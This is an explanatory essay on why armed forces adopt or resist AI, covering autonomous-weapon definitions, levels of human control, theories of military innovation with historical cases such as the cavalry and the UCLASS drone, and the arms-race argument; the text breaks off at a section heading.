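# Why militaries adopt or resist artificial intelligence, and the debate over autonomous weapons

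## What military AI is, and why it divides armed forces

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work for armed forces that would otherwise require human perception or judgment, such as writing computer code, sorting satellite pictures or recognising a tank in a video feed. The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public-radio story on an audit for Congress. Public debate concentrates on autonomous weapons, which can attack a target without a person approving the attack. Armed forces also disagree about AI because it affects which units get money, which skills can sustain a career, and whether a rival's forces will outmatch their own.

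### The main uses

Much of the military's use of AI is office work. Pentagon programmers now write software with AI tools, under rules that took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the rules treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that security or safety depends on. They cover mission-critical software, so even this use of AI can involve software closely tied to weapons. In logistics, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists, among other items, the US Army's goal of having autonomous boats carry supplies by fiscal year 2028.

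Intelligence analysis means turning more sensor data than any staff could read into a usable account of where the enemy is. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds into a single picture for the people who look for targets. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, point out in *Defining Autonomy* that Maven does not yet plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time, though the Pentagon has made it the core of a much wider command network.

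A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or priorities to people, who then decide. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that promotes the law of war, lists decision support as a concern separate from autonomous weapons, because the software can be unreliable and unpredictable even when a person makes the final decision.

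Other software runs on the weapon itself and helps it navigate or recognise objects. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an expendable drone that waits over an area and dives on a target), could keep pursuing a target after losing the radio link. A human pilot chose the target and controlled the drone until the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Bondar and Mande describe such automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine.

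The last category is weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects an enemy radar's emissions and destroys the radar without an operator selecting that particular target.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Harpy looks like a drone that a pilot steers by remote control. The two differ in who or what picks the target, and the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon is based on that difference. The Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, after a person has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition in the first version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted on its release in 2012, ended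 with "by a human operator". Dropping "human" seems to matter less than it looks, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank those targets, and steer itself into them. The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. A drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model, wherever it finds one, is an autonomous weapon. Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets.

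The ICRC's definition is close to the American one, but the organisation emphasises what the user does not know. According to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a person who activates such a weapon does "not know specifically who or what it will strike", nor exactly where or when. This is because the user chooses what the ICRC (2026) calls a generalized target profile, such as a certain kind of radar signal or the shape and heat of a vehicle. Sensors and software then trigger the strike when something in the surroundings matches that profile.

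Many armed drones are therefore not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. On the ICRC's reading, a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon either, so long as a human makes the decision. Bondar and Mande, however, argue that software which assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones can select and engage targets in the sense the directive describes, and that the Pentagon should treat that software as a weapon in its own right. Their proposal has some merit, because a rule that covers only the munition might not cover the choice of target. States also disagree over the definition, which has slowed the international talks. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

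### One attack, three kinds of control

Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners usually describe human control by where a person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and striking it. Militaries call the whole sequence, including the check on the result afterwards, the kill chain. To see how these positions differ, suppose a crew launches a loitering munition over a valley where enemy armoured vehicles are moving. Some minutes later, the onboard software matches the camera picture to its profile of an armoured vehicle.

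With a human in the loop, the munition sends the picture to an operator and keeps circling. She approves the attack, or refuses if she sees that the vehicle is a tractor. If the enemy jams the radio link before she answers, the munition does not attack.

With a human on the loop, the munition starts its dive without waiting for approval, and the operator watches and can call it off. If she does nothing, it now strikes. She can protect the tractor driver only if the link works, she is looking at the right screen and she reacts within the few seconds of the dive. Jamming can cut the link, and then she cannot stop the strike unless the designers have made the munition abort when it loses contact.

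With a human out of the loop, the operator has no part after activation. People make all their choices beforehand, when they set the area, the time limit and the target profile, so nobody can notice during the attack if the weapon mistakes a tractor for a target. Jamming makes no difference to the attack, which is a large part of its military appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the expected benefit of such weapons is that they can operate where communications fail.

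The briefing matches the first arrangement to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons and the third to full autonomy. The second causes confusion because the Pentagon classes a weapon under human supervision as a kind of autonomous weapon, while outsiders often take "on the loop" to mean that a human is in charge. American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that they approve each attack. The judgment may instead be about when, where and why to use the weapon at all. Campaigners and many states want the stricter standard of meaningful human control, under which people must understand and be able to limit each use of force.

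The same drone can also run in more than one of these ways. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator had to make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. How a drone like this is classified may therefore depend on whether one examines its software or its orders. The Pentagon's senior approval procedure covers some weapons with both modes, but orders can change overnight, and an outsider cannot determine them by inspecting the drone.

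### Old weapons, new software

Weapons with autonomous functions predate modern AI. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) includes the AK-630M, a Russian ship-defence gun that began development in 1963 and entered service in 1979. British forces have relied for decades on air-defence systems with autonomous functions, including the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Tom Watts raised these precedents with a parliamentary inquiry that had treated autonomous weapons as new, and quoted American diplomats making the same point. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also covers the Patriot air-defence missile, systems that protect tanks from incoming fire, and robotic sentry guns.

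Most of these older weapons have narrow uses. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), summarizing the survey, describes existing autonomous systems as mostly defensive, supervised by a human, and meant to fire by themselves only when an attack leaves people too little time to react. Loitering munitions were the only known offensive type, and people set their flight time, area and target category in advance. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions*, Watts and Bode caution that public information on loitering munitions is vague and sometimes contradictory, and that the rules a force follows in using them can't be inferred from a list of their technical abilities.

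The older systems generally run on simple rules that engineers wrote by hand, as the ICRC notes of air defence. A system might classify an object as a missile if it approaches the ship above a certain speed and on a certain course, or classify a signal as an enemy radar if it is on a certain frequency. Such rules work at sea or against radars, where few harmless objects look like the target. They work badly on land, because nobody can describe in advance how every truck looks from every angle, in rain or half hidden by a tree. With machine learning, engineers instead show a program thousands of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal values until its answers fit the labels. It can then recognise a truck that was not in those pictures, which makes it feasible to use autonomous weapons against vehicles and people in cluttered places.

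The drawback is that no one can find the rule by inspecting the finished program. The program may fail on scenes unlike its training pictures, and engineers may struggle to predict which ones. This loss of predictability is the ICRC's main worry about adding more complex AI to autonomous weapons, and the worry is as much legal as technical. A guide to the debate by the Turkish broadcaster A News explains that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to these weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike may find it hard to do any of these things.

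### Two fears of obsolescence

Armed forces respond to AI with a mixture of haste and reluctance, often within the same ministry. Unreliable technology and legal doubt alone don't explain this mixture, since they would make everyone cautious. Obsolescence pressure, the fear that a new technology will make existing forces, weapons or skills less valuable, partly explains it, because that fear can lead to either haste or reluctance depending on who feels it.

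States adopt military AI faster when they fear that a rival's forces will outclass their own. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. He suggested that cheap drones could do the same to expensive weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) adds that France went on to win the war, which Hegseth did not mention. A new weapon can therefore decide a battle without giving a lasting advantage. The same fear appears in American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage saying that the speed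 of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." The passage leaves open whether rivals have already made that much progress.

The other fear slows adoption. It arises when a branch, a profession or a manufacturer expects the new technology to replace it. A tank officer's promotion depends on there being tanks to command. A company that builds crewed aircraft loses orders if its customer turns to drones. The plans of October 2026 give these groups reason for concern. The Army's instructions call for autonomous units across aviation, armour and artillery and for more careers in robotics, and the office in charge of the Pentagon's project can recommend moving money between programmes. Bondar and Mande even claim that the services cannot give up their older systems on their own, and want an outside body to do it.

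This evidence is indirect, because it shows who stands to lose but not that anyone resists for that reason. Motives are hard to separate, since a pilot who says that a drone cannot do his job may be protecting the job or may be right. People with a stake in the systems' success also have doubts. Six of ten officials involved in building AI systems for the Pentagon told the congressional auditors that their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, KJZZ reported.

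The first question is what drives armed forces to adopt AI. The second is what holds them back, and how much of their resistance is sound caution. The third is whether limits on military AI, above all the requirement that humans have a say over attacks, can survive once a state believes its rivals have dropped them.

The evidence consists of theories of military innovation and the historical cases behind them, official orders and budgets, contracts and court rulings, observation of recent wars, experiments and surveys, legal and moral argument, and the record of negotiations. Each kind is incomplete. For example, an order shows what a government wants its forces to do, but only an audit or a war shows whether they did it.

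## Theories of military innovation and the historical cases behind them

Fear of obsolescence is much older than AI, and scholars have argued since the 1980s over how armed forces respond to it. They draw mostly on historical cases, especially the tank and the aircraft carrier. In this literature, new equipment alone does not count as an innovation. *Innovation Lost* (Turner and Wickert, 2016) uses criteria from the scholar Adam Grissom, under which a change must alter how a force operates in the field, have significant scope and impact, and make the force more effective. By these criteria, navies innovated when they massed aircraft on carriers as a striking force, not when they bought aeroplanes to scout for their battleships.

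### Who pushes change through

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen argues that civilians push militaries to innovate. He tests two theories on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. One of them, organisation theory, treats an army as a bureaucracy that depends on routine. Officers must get thousands of people to act together under fire, so they drill them in a doctrine, a shared way of fighting. According to the Niskanen Center, Posen later argued that militaries adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty. An untried doctrine brings that uncertainty back. In an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Reimagining the Way the U.S. Prepares for Future Wars*, Kelly Grieco says that militaries repeat what worked before, which serves them well only while warfare changes slowly.

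Balance-of-power theory adds outside threats as a cause of innovation. Civilian leaders mostly leave the generals alone in quiet times and intervene when a rival grows dangerous. Rivals can frighten each other into such interventions, a pattern scholars call a security dilemma. Since civilians rarely know enough to redesign a force, they rely on "mavericks", officers willing to break with their own service.

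In 1930s Britain, for example, the Royal Air Force wanted bombers because its leaders believed that only the threat of retaliation could protect the country from air attack. They were also attached to bombing as a mission, since it was their main argument for having a separate air force. Ministers alarmed by German rearmament pressed for fighters, which were cheaper and, with radar, now had a good chance of finding an incoming raid. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, supplied the expertise that ministers lacked, and his fighters won the Battle of Britain in 1940. Posen gives a similar account of German armoured warfare, in which Hitler backed tank officers against more cautious generals.

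Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), gives civilians a much smaller role. In his account, a respected senior officer forms an idea of what the next war will demand, turns it into new tasks, and creates a path to high rank for young officers who master them. Ambitious officers would otherwise avoid the new speciality. Even with this path, change takes about a generation because the young officers need time to rise.

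Rosen's history of American carriers centres on Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (2014), the aviators at first objected to having a battleship man over them. But Moffett's standing among battleship admirals helped him protect the aviators' careers, and from 1926 the law reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications. The Royal Navy had pioneered the carrier, but the Royal Air Force controlled its aircraft for most of the interwar years, so British naval officers had little chance of rising through flying. This contrast supports Rosen's theory, but the 1926 law fits it less well because Congress passed it, which means civilians helped build the career path in his own best case. His theory also suggests judging the Pentagon's planned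 Autonomous Warfare Command by whether officers who serve in it win promotion.

Turner and Wickert describe two further schools. Owen Cote and Harvey Sapolsky think that services innovate when they compete with one another for a mission and its budget. Theo Farrell and Elizabeth Kier emphasize culture, meaning what a force's members regard as proper soldiering. Kier and Posen both study the French army in the same decade but disagree about why its doctrine was defensive. Kier attributes it to the officers' conviction that conscripts who served only a year could not carry out an offensive.

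### Adoption capacity

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asks which countries can adopt an innovation once someone has shown that it works. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that this depends on how much money the innovation requires, measured mainly by the cost of each unit, and how much a force must change its recruiting, training and operations to adopt it. Horowitz calls a force's ability to make such changes its organisational capital. A state that cannot afford an innovation or cannot reorganise for it can still counter it, form alliances or move towards neutrality, according to *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book.

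The aircraft carrier scores high on both variables. A navy has to pay for the ship, the aircraft, the escorts and the dockyards, and no civilian industry shares the cost of equipment for landing aircraft on ships. It must also train pilots to land on a moving deck, organise hundreds of people to launch and recover aircraft safely, and put aviators in charge of the operations admirals value most. The theory therefore predicts that few states will adopt carriers, that they will do so slowly, and that other states will build submarines or anti-ship missiles, or rely on an ally that has carriers.

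The history of aircraft carriers mostly fits the theory. Only the United States, Japan and Britain fought the Second World War with large carrier forces. The Soviet case is more informative because money was not the only obstacle. According to Al Jundi's review of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Soviet navy had funds and experts who had studied Germany's experience, but it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones, partly because it was not organised to run such a fleet. Even the Americans needed a long time to adapt. *War on the Waves*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine, treats the years from 1929 to 1944 as a period in which the US Navy learned to use a weapon it already owned. Another article in the magazine dates the end of the American battleship programme to the aftermath of Midway, the carrier battle of June 1942, twenty years after the Navy commissioned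 its first carrier.

Horowitz published before cheap drones or large language models mattered in war, but his variables extend easily to them. A small drone with a camera and an explosive charge is cheap and uses parts that civilian factories already make in bulk. An infantry platoon can add one without changing much else. The theory therefore predicts fast, wide adoption, including by poor states and armed groups, and little lasting advantage for the first adopter. *A Requiem for Defense Innovation* (2023) describes something close to this in Ukraine, where both sides used commercial technology alongside their most expensive weapons. A force built around drones, however, needs full-time operators, jamming specialists, repair workshops and a purchasing system that can keep up with frequent design changes, so the theory implies that many armies have drones but few have reorganised to get the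 most from them.

Targeting software costs little to copy, but it is useless without satellites or other sensors, secure networks and large amounts of labelled data. Rich states have already paid for much of this. Organisational change is harder, because intelligence analysts, artillery officers and lawyers must work from the same data, and commanders must decide how far to trust the software's suggestions. Wealthy forces are therefore likely to buy such software quickly but take much longer to use it well, in which case a count of licences or contracts would overstate adoption.

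Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is so expensive that only a few companies and states can do it, but serving an additional user costs little. The theory therefore implies a small number of builders and a large number of users, many of whom depend on a foreign state or a private company, much as weaker navies depended on allies with carriers. The use of models for office work such as summarising reports should spread first because it fits existing routines. Letting a model plan operations should come later and meet more resistance because it changes who decides.

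These predictions are plausible, but they expose a weakness in the theory. How much organisational change a technology requires depends on what a force chooses to do with it, so an analyst who sees slow adoption can always conclude that the required change must have been large. The theory is testable only if someone estimates the required change beforehand.

### How easily rivals can copy

Horowitz's cost variable may also understate how hard a weapon is to adopt if a rival cannot make it at any reasonable price. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this is increasingly true of advanced weapons. Many scholars had assumed that rising states have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy the leader and skip the cost of research. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British ship that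 had made earlier types obsolete. A century later, China was still struggling to match American fighter jets, despite having far better access to foreign information than Germany had. Gilli and Gilli attribute this difference to the exponential growth in the complexity of weapons.

The stealth shaping, engines, sensors and software of a modern aircraft interact, so a small fault in any of them can ruin the mission. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. In War on the Rocks, they point out that a rate of just 5.9 software defects per 1,000 lines of code means 5,900 per million, and a modern fighter runs on millions of lines. Stolen blueprints don't contain the experience that engineers gain by finding and fixing such faults. Gilli and Gilli apply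 the same reasoning to advanced uncrewed aircraft, which need most of the same technology.

A critic in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) asks why governments need export controls, patents and anti-proliferation treaties if complexity already protects the leader. The critic also faults the original article for saying little about the arms trade, through which a state can buy what it cannot build. The objection about legal controls isn't decisive, since a ban on selling jet engines works best when engines are hard to make. The arms trade is a more serious omission, because Horowitz's theory is about who uses a weapon, and a buyer can use one without being able to design it. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the dispute in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal as the original article.

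Small attack drones and AI models are both easier to copy than a stealth fighter. Civilian suppliers have already solved most of the drone's engineering problems. A trained AI model is a file, so a state that steals it, or downloads it once it is published, immediately has the same model as its rival. Connecting the model reliably to sensors, radios and weapons is still difficult. For military AI, the complexity argument therefore applies mainly to whole systems, and it gives governments little reason to expect that they can keep cheap drones or software to themselves.

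### Cavalry officers and the tank

The most familiar example of military resistance to change is the survival of horse cavalry. In a 1958 essay, the historian Edward Katzenbach asked why armies kept it for decades after machine guns had made mounted charges suicidal. Later writers have used the cavalryman as shorthand for an officer who refuses to see that war is changing.

The American cavalry of the 1920s had some practical reasons to prefer horses to tanks. In a passage quoted by the U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks*, Katzenbach himself described American cavalrymen as mounted infantry, who rode to the fight and then dismounted. Horses carried them across country without roads or fuel depots. Cavalrymen considered the tank a "deaf and blind" machine, which was a fair criticism in 1920. The tanks of the First World War moved at about walking pace and broke down constantly, and their crews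 could barely see out or communicate with anyone. Congress had also assigned tanks to the infantry, so the cavalry had no formal claim to them.

By the late 1930s the technical case against replacing horses had weakened. Tanks had become faster and more reliable, many carried radios, and the cavalry had a mechanised brigade of its own. Major General John Herr, who became chief of cavalry in 1938, would accept more mechanised units but would not convert horse regiments to create them. Self-interest, or at least loyalty to a branch, explains that position better than doubt about engines does. The position also failed to protect the cavalry. After Germany's tanks helped defeat France, the Army created a separate Armored Force in July 1940, which took over the mobile role that the cavalry might have had. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, abolished Herr's office in 1942.

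The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, which is sympathetic to Herr, claims that his falling-out with Marshall kept capable horse units out of the war. The Soviet army used mounted troops until 1945, so horses still had some military value. But Herr needed to show that horse units deserved scarce men and money more than armoured units did, which is much harder. The case is closer to Rosen's theory than to Posen's because a soldier rather than a civilian forced the change, and he did it by giving tank officers a branch in which to make careers. However, Rosen's account of slow generational change fits poorly with a reform that followed within weeks of a foreign catastrophe.

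### Pilots and drones in the Air Force

Air Force pilots had more to lose than the cavalry did, because nearly all of their service's leaders had risen by flying crewed aircraft. Flying the Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone that entered service in the 1990s, offered no such path to leadership. Its pilots worked from a ground station, often after an unwelcome transfer from a crewed aircraft. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, ground commanders wanted far more drone surveillance than they were getting. Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained publicly in 2008 that getting more of it from the services was "like pulling teeth". The Air Force then quickly expanded its drone fleet and created a separate career field for drone pilots. Gates's pressure can be read as evidence for Posen's theory, and the new career field as evidence for Rosen's.

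The pilots' doubts had some basis. Predators crashed often and could survive only where the enemy had no serious air defences, as in Afghanistan but not in a war with China. The Air Force, which was run by pilots, also required trained pilots to fly them. That rule is harder to defend on technical grounds alone, because the Army let enlisted soldiers operate a similar drone that took off and landed automatically.

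The evidence that pilots also blocked a drone built for high-end combat is weaker. In 2003 the Pentagon merged separate Air Force and Navy projects into one programme for armed drones that could operate deep in defended territory. The Pentagon's 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic review of strategy and forces, called for ending the joint programme and directed the Air Force to develop a new bomber. POGO (2018), the newsletter of a Washington watchdog group, portrays the Air Force as happy to get a crewed bomber instead of a combat drone. Turner and Wickert, however, say the Air Force wanted an uncrewed bomber at that point. They also say that hundreds of billions of dollars were committed in 2006 to the F-35, a crewed fighter, which left less money for anything else. A preference for crewed aircraft may have influenced that commitment too, but the 2006 decision on the drone does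 not prove it.

### The strike drone that became a tanker

The Navy's half of the joint programme led to the X-47B, a tailless jet built to show that an uncrewed combat aircraft could operate from a carrier. Northrop Grumman won the contract to build two in 2007, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Chronicle of the Salty Dogs*. The X-47B flew in 2011, landed on a carrier in 2013 and later refuelled autonomously in the air. An article in War on the Rocks, which calls naval aviators "winged Luddites", claims that the aircraft's repeated landings were so precise that they dented the deck. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration.

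While the demonstrator was succeeding, the Navy was reducing its ambitions for UCLASS, the operational aircraft meant to follow it. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) and, for 2016, on *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) from GAO, Congress's audit office.

| Year | Main tasks | Where the drone would fly |
| --- | --- | --- |
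| 1999 | Reconnaissance ahead of crewed attack aircraft | Protected airspace |
| 2003 | Precision strike, attacks on air defences, electronic attack, surveillance | Deep in denied enemy territory |
| 2006 | Precision strike, attacks on air defences, surveillance | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | Precision strike, surveillance | Highly contested airspace |
| 2013 | Surveillance, counter-terrorism, light strike | Mostly uncontested airspace |
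| 2016 | Refuelling other aircraft, some surveillance | Largely uncontested airspace |

The largest cut came in December 2012, when the Pentagon's requirements council reduced the planned weapons load from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000 and made affordability the first priority. The aircraft needed to keep one surveillance patrol going could cost no more than $150 million in total. The Navy also wanted the drone to stay up for 14 hours without refuelling. Based on the figures in Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For UCLASS*, it would have had about three times the range of the carrier version of the F-35 and a quarter of the bombload.

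Navy officials said they could start with this simpler aircraft and improve it. In a hearing covered by CSBA's *Navy Program at Center of Drone Survivability Debate*, outside analysts replied that the endurance requirement would make the design a "dead end". Long endurance favours a light airframe with long wings, and engineers can't add stealth or a large weapons bay to such an airframe later. GAO found that the dispute delayed the main contract by about three years. Congress more than doubled the Navy's request for 2016 and demanded a drone that could penetrate defended airspace. In February 2016 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cancelled UCLASS anyway and replaced it with a tanker, now called the MQ-25 Stingray, in a budget that also funded more crewed fighters.

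The direct evidence of self-interest comes from unnamed people. In 2014 USNI News cited several Navy, Pentagon and industry sources who said that the Navy had cut the drone's strike role largely to protect a future crewed fighter. One former senior official said that anyone who wanted to avoid the competition would restrict the drone to surveillance and light strike. The Navy denied a direct connection. Pilots certainly had an incentive to resist, because the savings from drones would come out of their own community. Robert Martinage, a former Navy official whom Turner and Wickert quote, estimated that the Navy could buy about half as many drones as crewed aircraft and fly each less than half as often, because it would have no pilots to train.

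There were also reasonable doubts. USNI News reported that the Navy could not afford three advanced aircraft programmes at once. The X-47B had shown that a drone could land on a carrier, but not that it could find a hidden missile launcher, tell it from a lorry and decide whether to attack when its radio link had failed. In The War Zone's *Navy's Aviation Boss Lays Out Big Vision for Drone-Packed Carrier Air Wings*, a Navy aviation chief still named air combat, target verification and the rules of engagement as obstacles. The U.S. Naval Institute's *We Won't Be Launching Sharks with Lasers on Their Foreheads* (2016) defended the tanker as a prudent next step and argued that a person on the spot should answer for each attack.

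Turner and Wickert, both from the Air Force, dismiss the technical doubts, calling the technology "proven and mature." They also rule out a lack of funding and conclude that bureaucratic resistance killed the strike drone. Later events make their confidence look excessive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026), even the tanker did not make its first developmental flight until April 2026. The Pentagon now expects it to enter service in 2029, four years late, at $255.8 million per aircraft. The stated causes include production problems and a labor strike at the factory, so the delay is weak evidence of problems with autonomy itself. But a stealthy strike drone would have had the same production risks and several more.

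Affordability was probably a real constraint, but it cannot explain why the Navy gave up the more capable drone and not the crewed fighter. People who had spent their careers flying did much of the ranking of programmes, and the Navy accepted a drone that helped its pilots fly further instead of one that would have done their job. Civilians were on both sides. USNI News listed the Navy secretary among the supporters of the more capable drone and the Navy's civilian head of acquisition among the supporters of the cheaper one. That split is a problem for Turner and Wickert's claim that the case matches Posen's model "precisely", as is the fact that Congress intervened on behalf of the new weapon and lost. The absence of a senior naval champion, which they also emphasise, fits Rosen's theory better. In *Beyond UCLASS* (2014), the Center for a New American Security had borrowed Horowitz's idea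 of organisational capital and called the decision an early test of the Navy's.

### When the enthusiasts were wrong

Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, describes how a force can harm itself by embracing a new weapon, whereas all three earlier stories encourage the reader to favor one. The process begins when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its leaders gamble on a new capability that they hope will close the gap, and they fund it by cutting older ones before they know whether it works. In wartime they find that it cannot do everything alone, and the enemy exploits the lack of the capabilities they cut.

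His main case in a later article, *Dangerous Changes*, is the British Army's adoption of the tank, which complements the case of the American cavalry. Some British officers between the wars believed that tanks could win battles largely by themselves, and the army formed armoured units with too little infantry and artillery. In North Africa, German commanders drew British tanks onto concealed anti-tank guns, which infantry and artillery might have dealt with. Like the American enthusiasts, the British ones were right about the tank's value, but they overestimated how far it could replace infantry and artillery.

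A more recent example is Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan of the early 2000s for a family of light vehicles linked by a network. The plan assumed that soldiers would see the enemy first and so need less armour. Roadside bombs in Iraq, which struck without warning, undermined that assumption, and the Pentagon cancelled the vehicles in 2009 after years of spending. *Transforming Military Power since the Cold War* counts the programme among the failures of its period, although it credits networking in general with making forces more effective. In *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, Andrews and Macdonald (2016) warned that advocates of new technology overlook such risks.

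Kuo's mechanism bears directly on obsolescence pressure. A ministry that fears a rival's drones but has no new money will be tempted to pay for its own by retiring tanks or artillery. The war in Ukraine has reopened the question of whether tanks are obsolete. An officer who objects to the trade, whatever his motives, may be right that the replacement is not ready.

### Few cases, chosen afterwards

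The great advantage of historical evidence is that historians can reconstruct motives from letters, diaries and minutes that were private at the time. But the literature rests on a small number of episodes, most of them American or European and many from between the world wars. Each episode has so many possible causes that several theories can explain it. The aircraft carrier, for example, supports Rosen's argument about careers and Horowitz's about cost, and the law of 1926 offers some support for Posen's.

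The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Scholars study the tank and the carrier because they know both succeeded, so anyone who doubted them looks foolish in hindsight. Historians rarely write about officers who correctly resisted a bad idea, because rejected ideas leave little to study. Definitions that count a change as innovation only if it makes a force more effective add to the bias by excluding failures. No one can tell from these histories how often resistance to a new weapon was wise, because nobody has counted the weapons that should have been resisted.

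Researchers who study cases still in progress avoid hindsight but cannot see the outcome. Turner and Wickert admit that earlier studies of weapons programmes could draw on years of reflection. They published their own conclusions in the same academic year that the Pentagon cancelled UCLASS. Ten years later, its replacement has yet to enter service, and neither aircraft has been used in war.

More cases would help only if scholars could measure what they are comparing. Horowitz also applied his theory to suicide bombing, which gave him many armed groups to compare. He used a group's age to gauge its organisational flexibility, reasoning that older groups are more set in their ways. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, object that size is a better measure. Both measures would be less useful for comparing defence ministries adopting AI, since almost all of them are old and large.

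## The argument that competition forces adoption

Many officials think they can decide how fast to adopt AI without consulting the history of tanks and carriers, because they believe their rivals leave them no choice. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI gives an armed force a decisive gain in speed, or in mass, meaning the number of weapons it can bring to a battle.
2. Rivals will take that gain as soon as they can.
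3. A state that waits will lose the next war, or will have to back down to avoid it.
4. Restraint is therefore unsafe, even for a state that would prefer a world in which everyone held back.

An official can dislike autonomous weapons and still accept the argument that competition forces militaries to adopt them. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, came close to that position in 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes his promise that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. Work then conceded that the Pentagon might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

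Ten years later the Pentagon's leaders were less hesitant. In a Department of War (2026) memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not estimate either risk or define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. A later strategy covering warships and Marine units repeats the comparison, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

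Fast adoption also has supporters outside the government. An article promoted in June by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that competitors will eclipse the Pentagon if it fails to adapt to drones and AI. The United States long had a large lead in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but the article says it is unlikely to have one in drones and AI.

### Insecurity that nobody intends

The argument is a version of the security dilemma. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself "decrease the security of others." Suppose neither of two neighbouring states wants a war, but one automates its air defences so that they react within seconds. The other state's planners see that their own missiles have become less useful, and they cannot be sure the same software won't support an attack. They automate too, and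 the first state's planners take this as proof that they were right to start.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applies the idea to AI and adds a qualification from the political scientist Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking, and does harm only through the rival's response. A state that expects such a response may still do best to arm, but both sides can end up worse off than they began. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant advantage.

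### A game with two states

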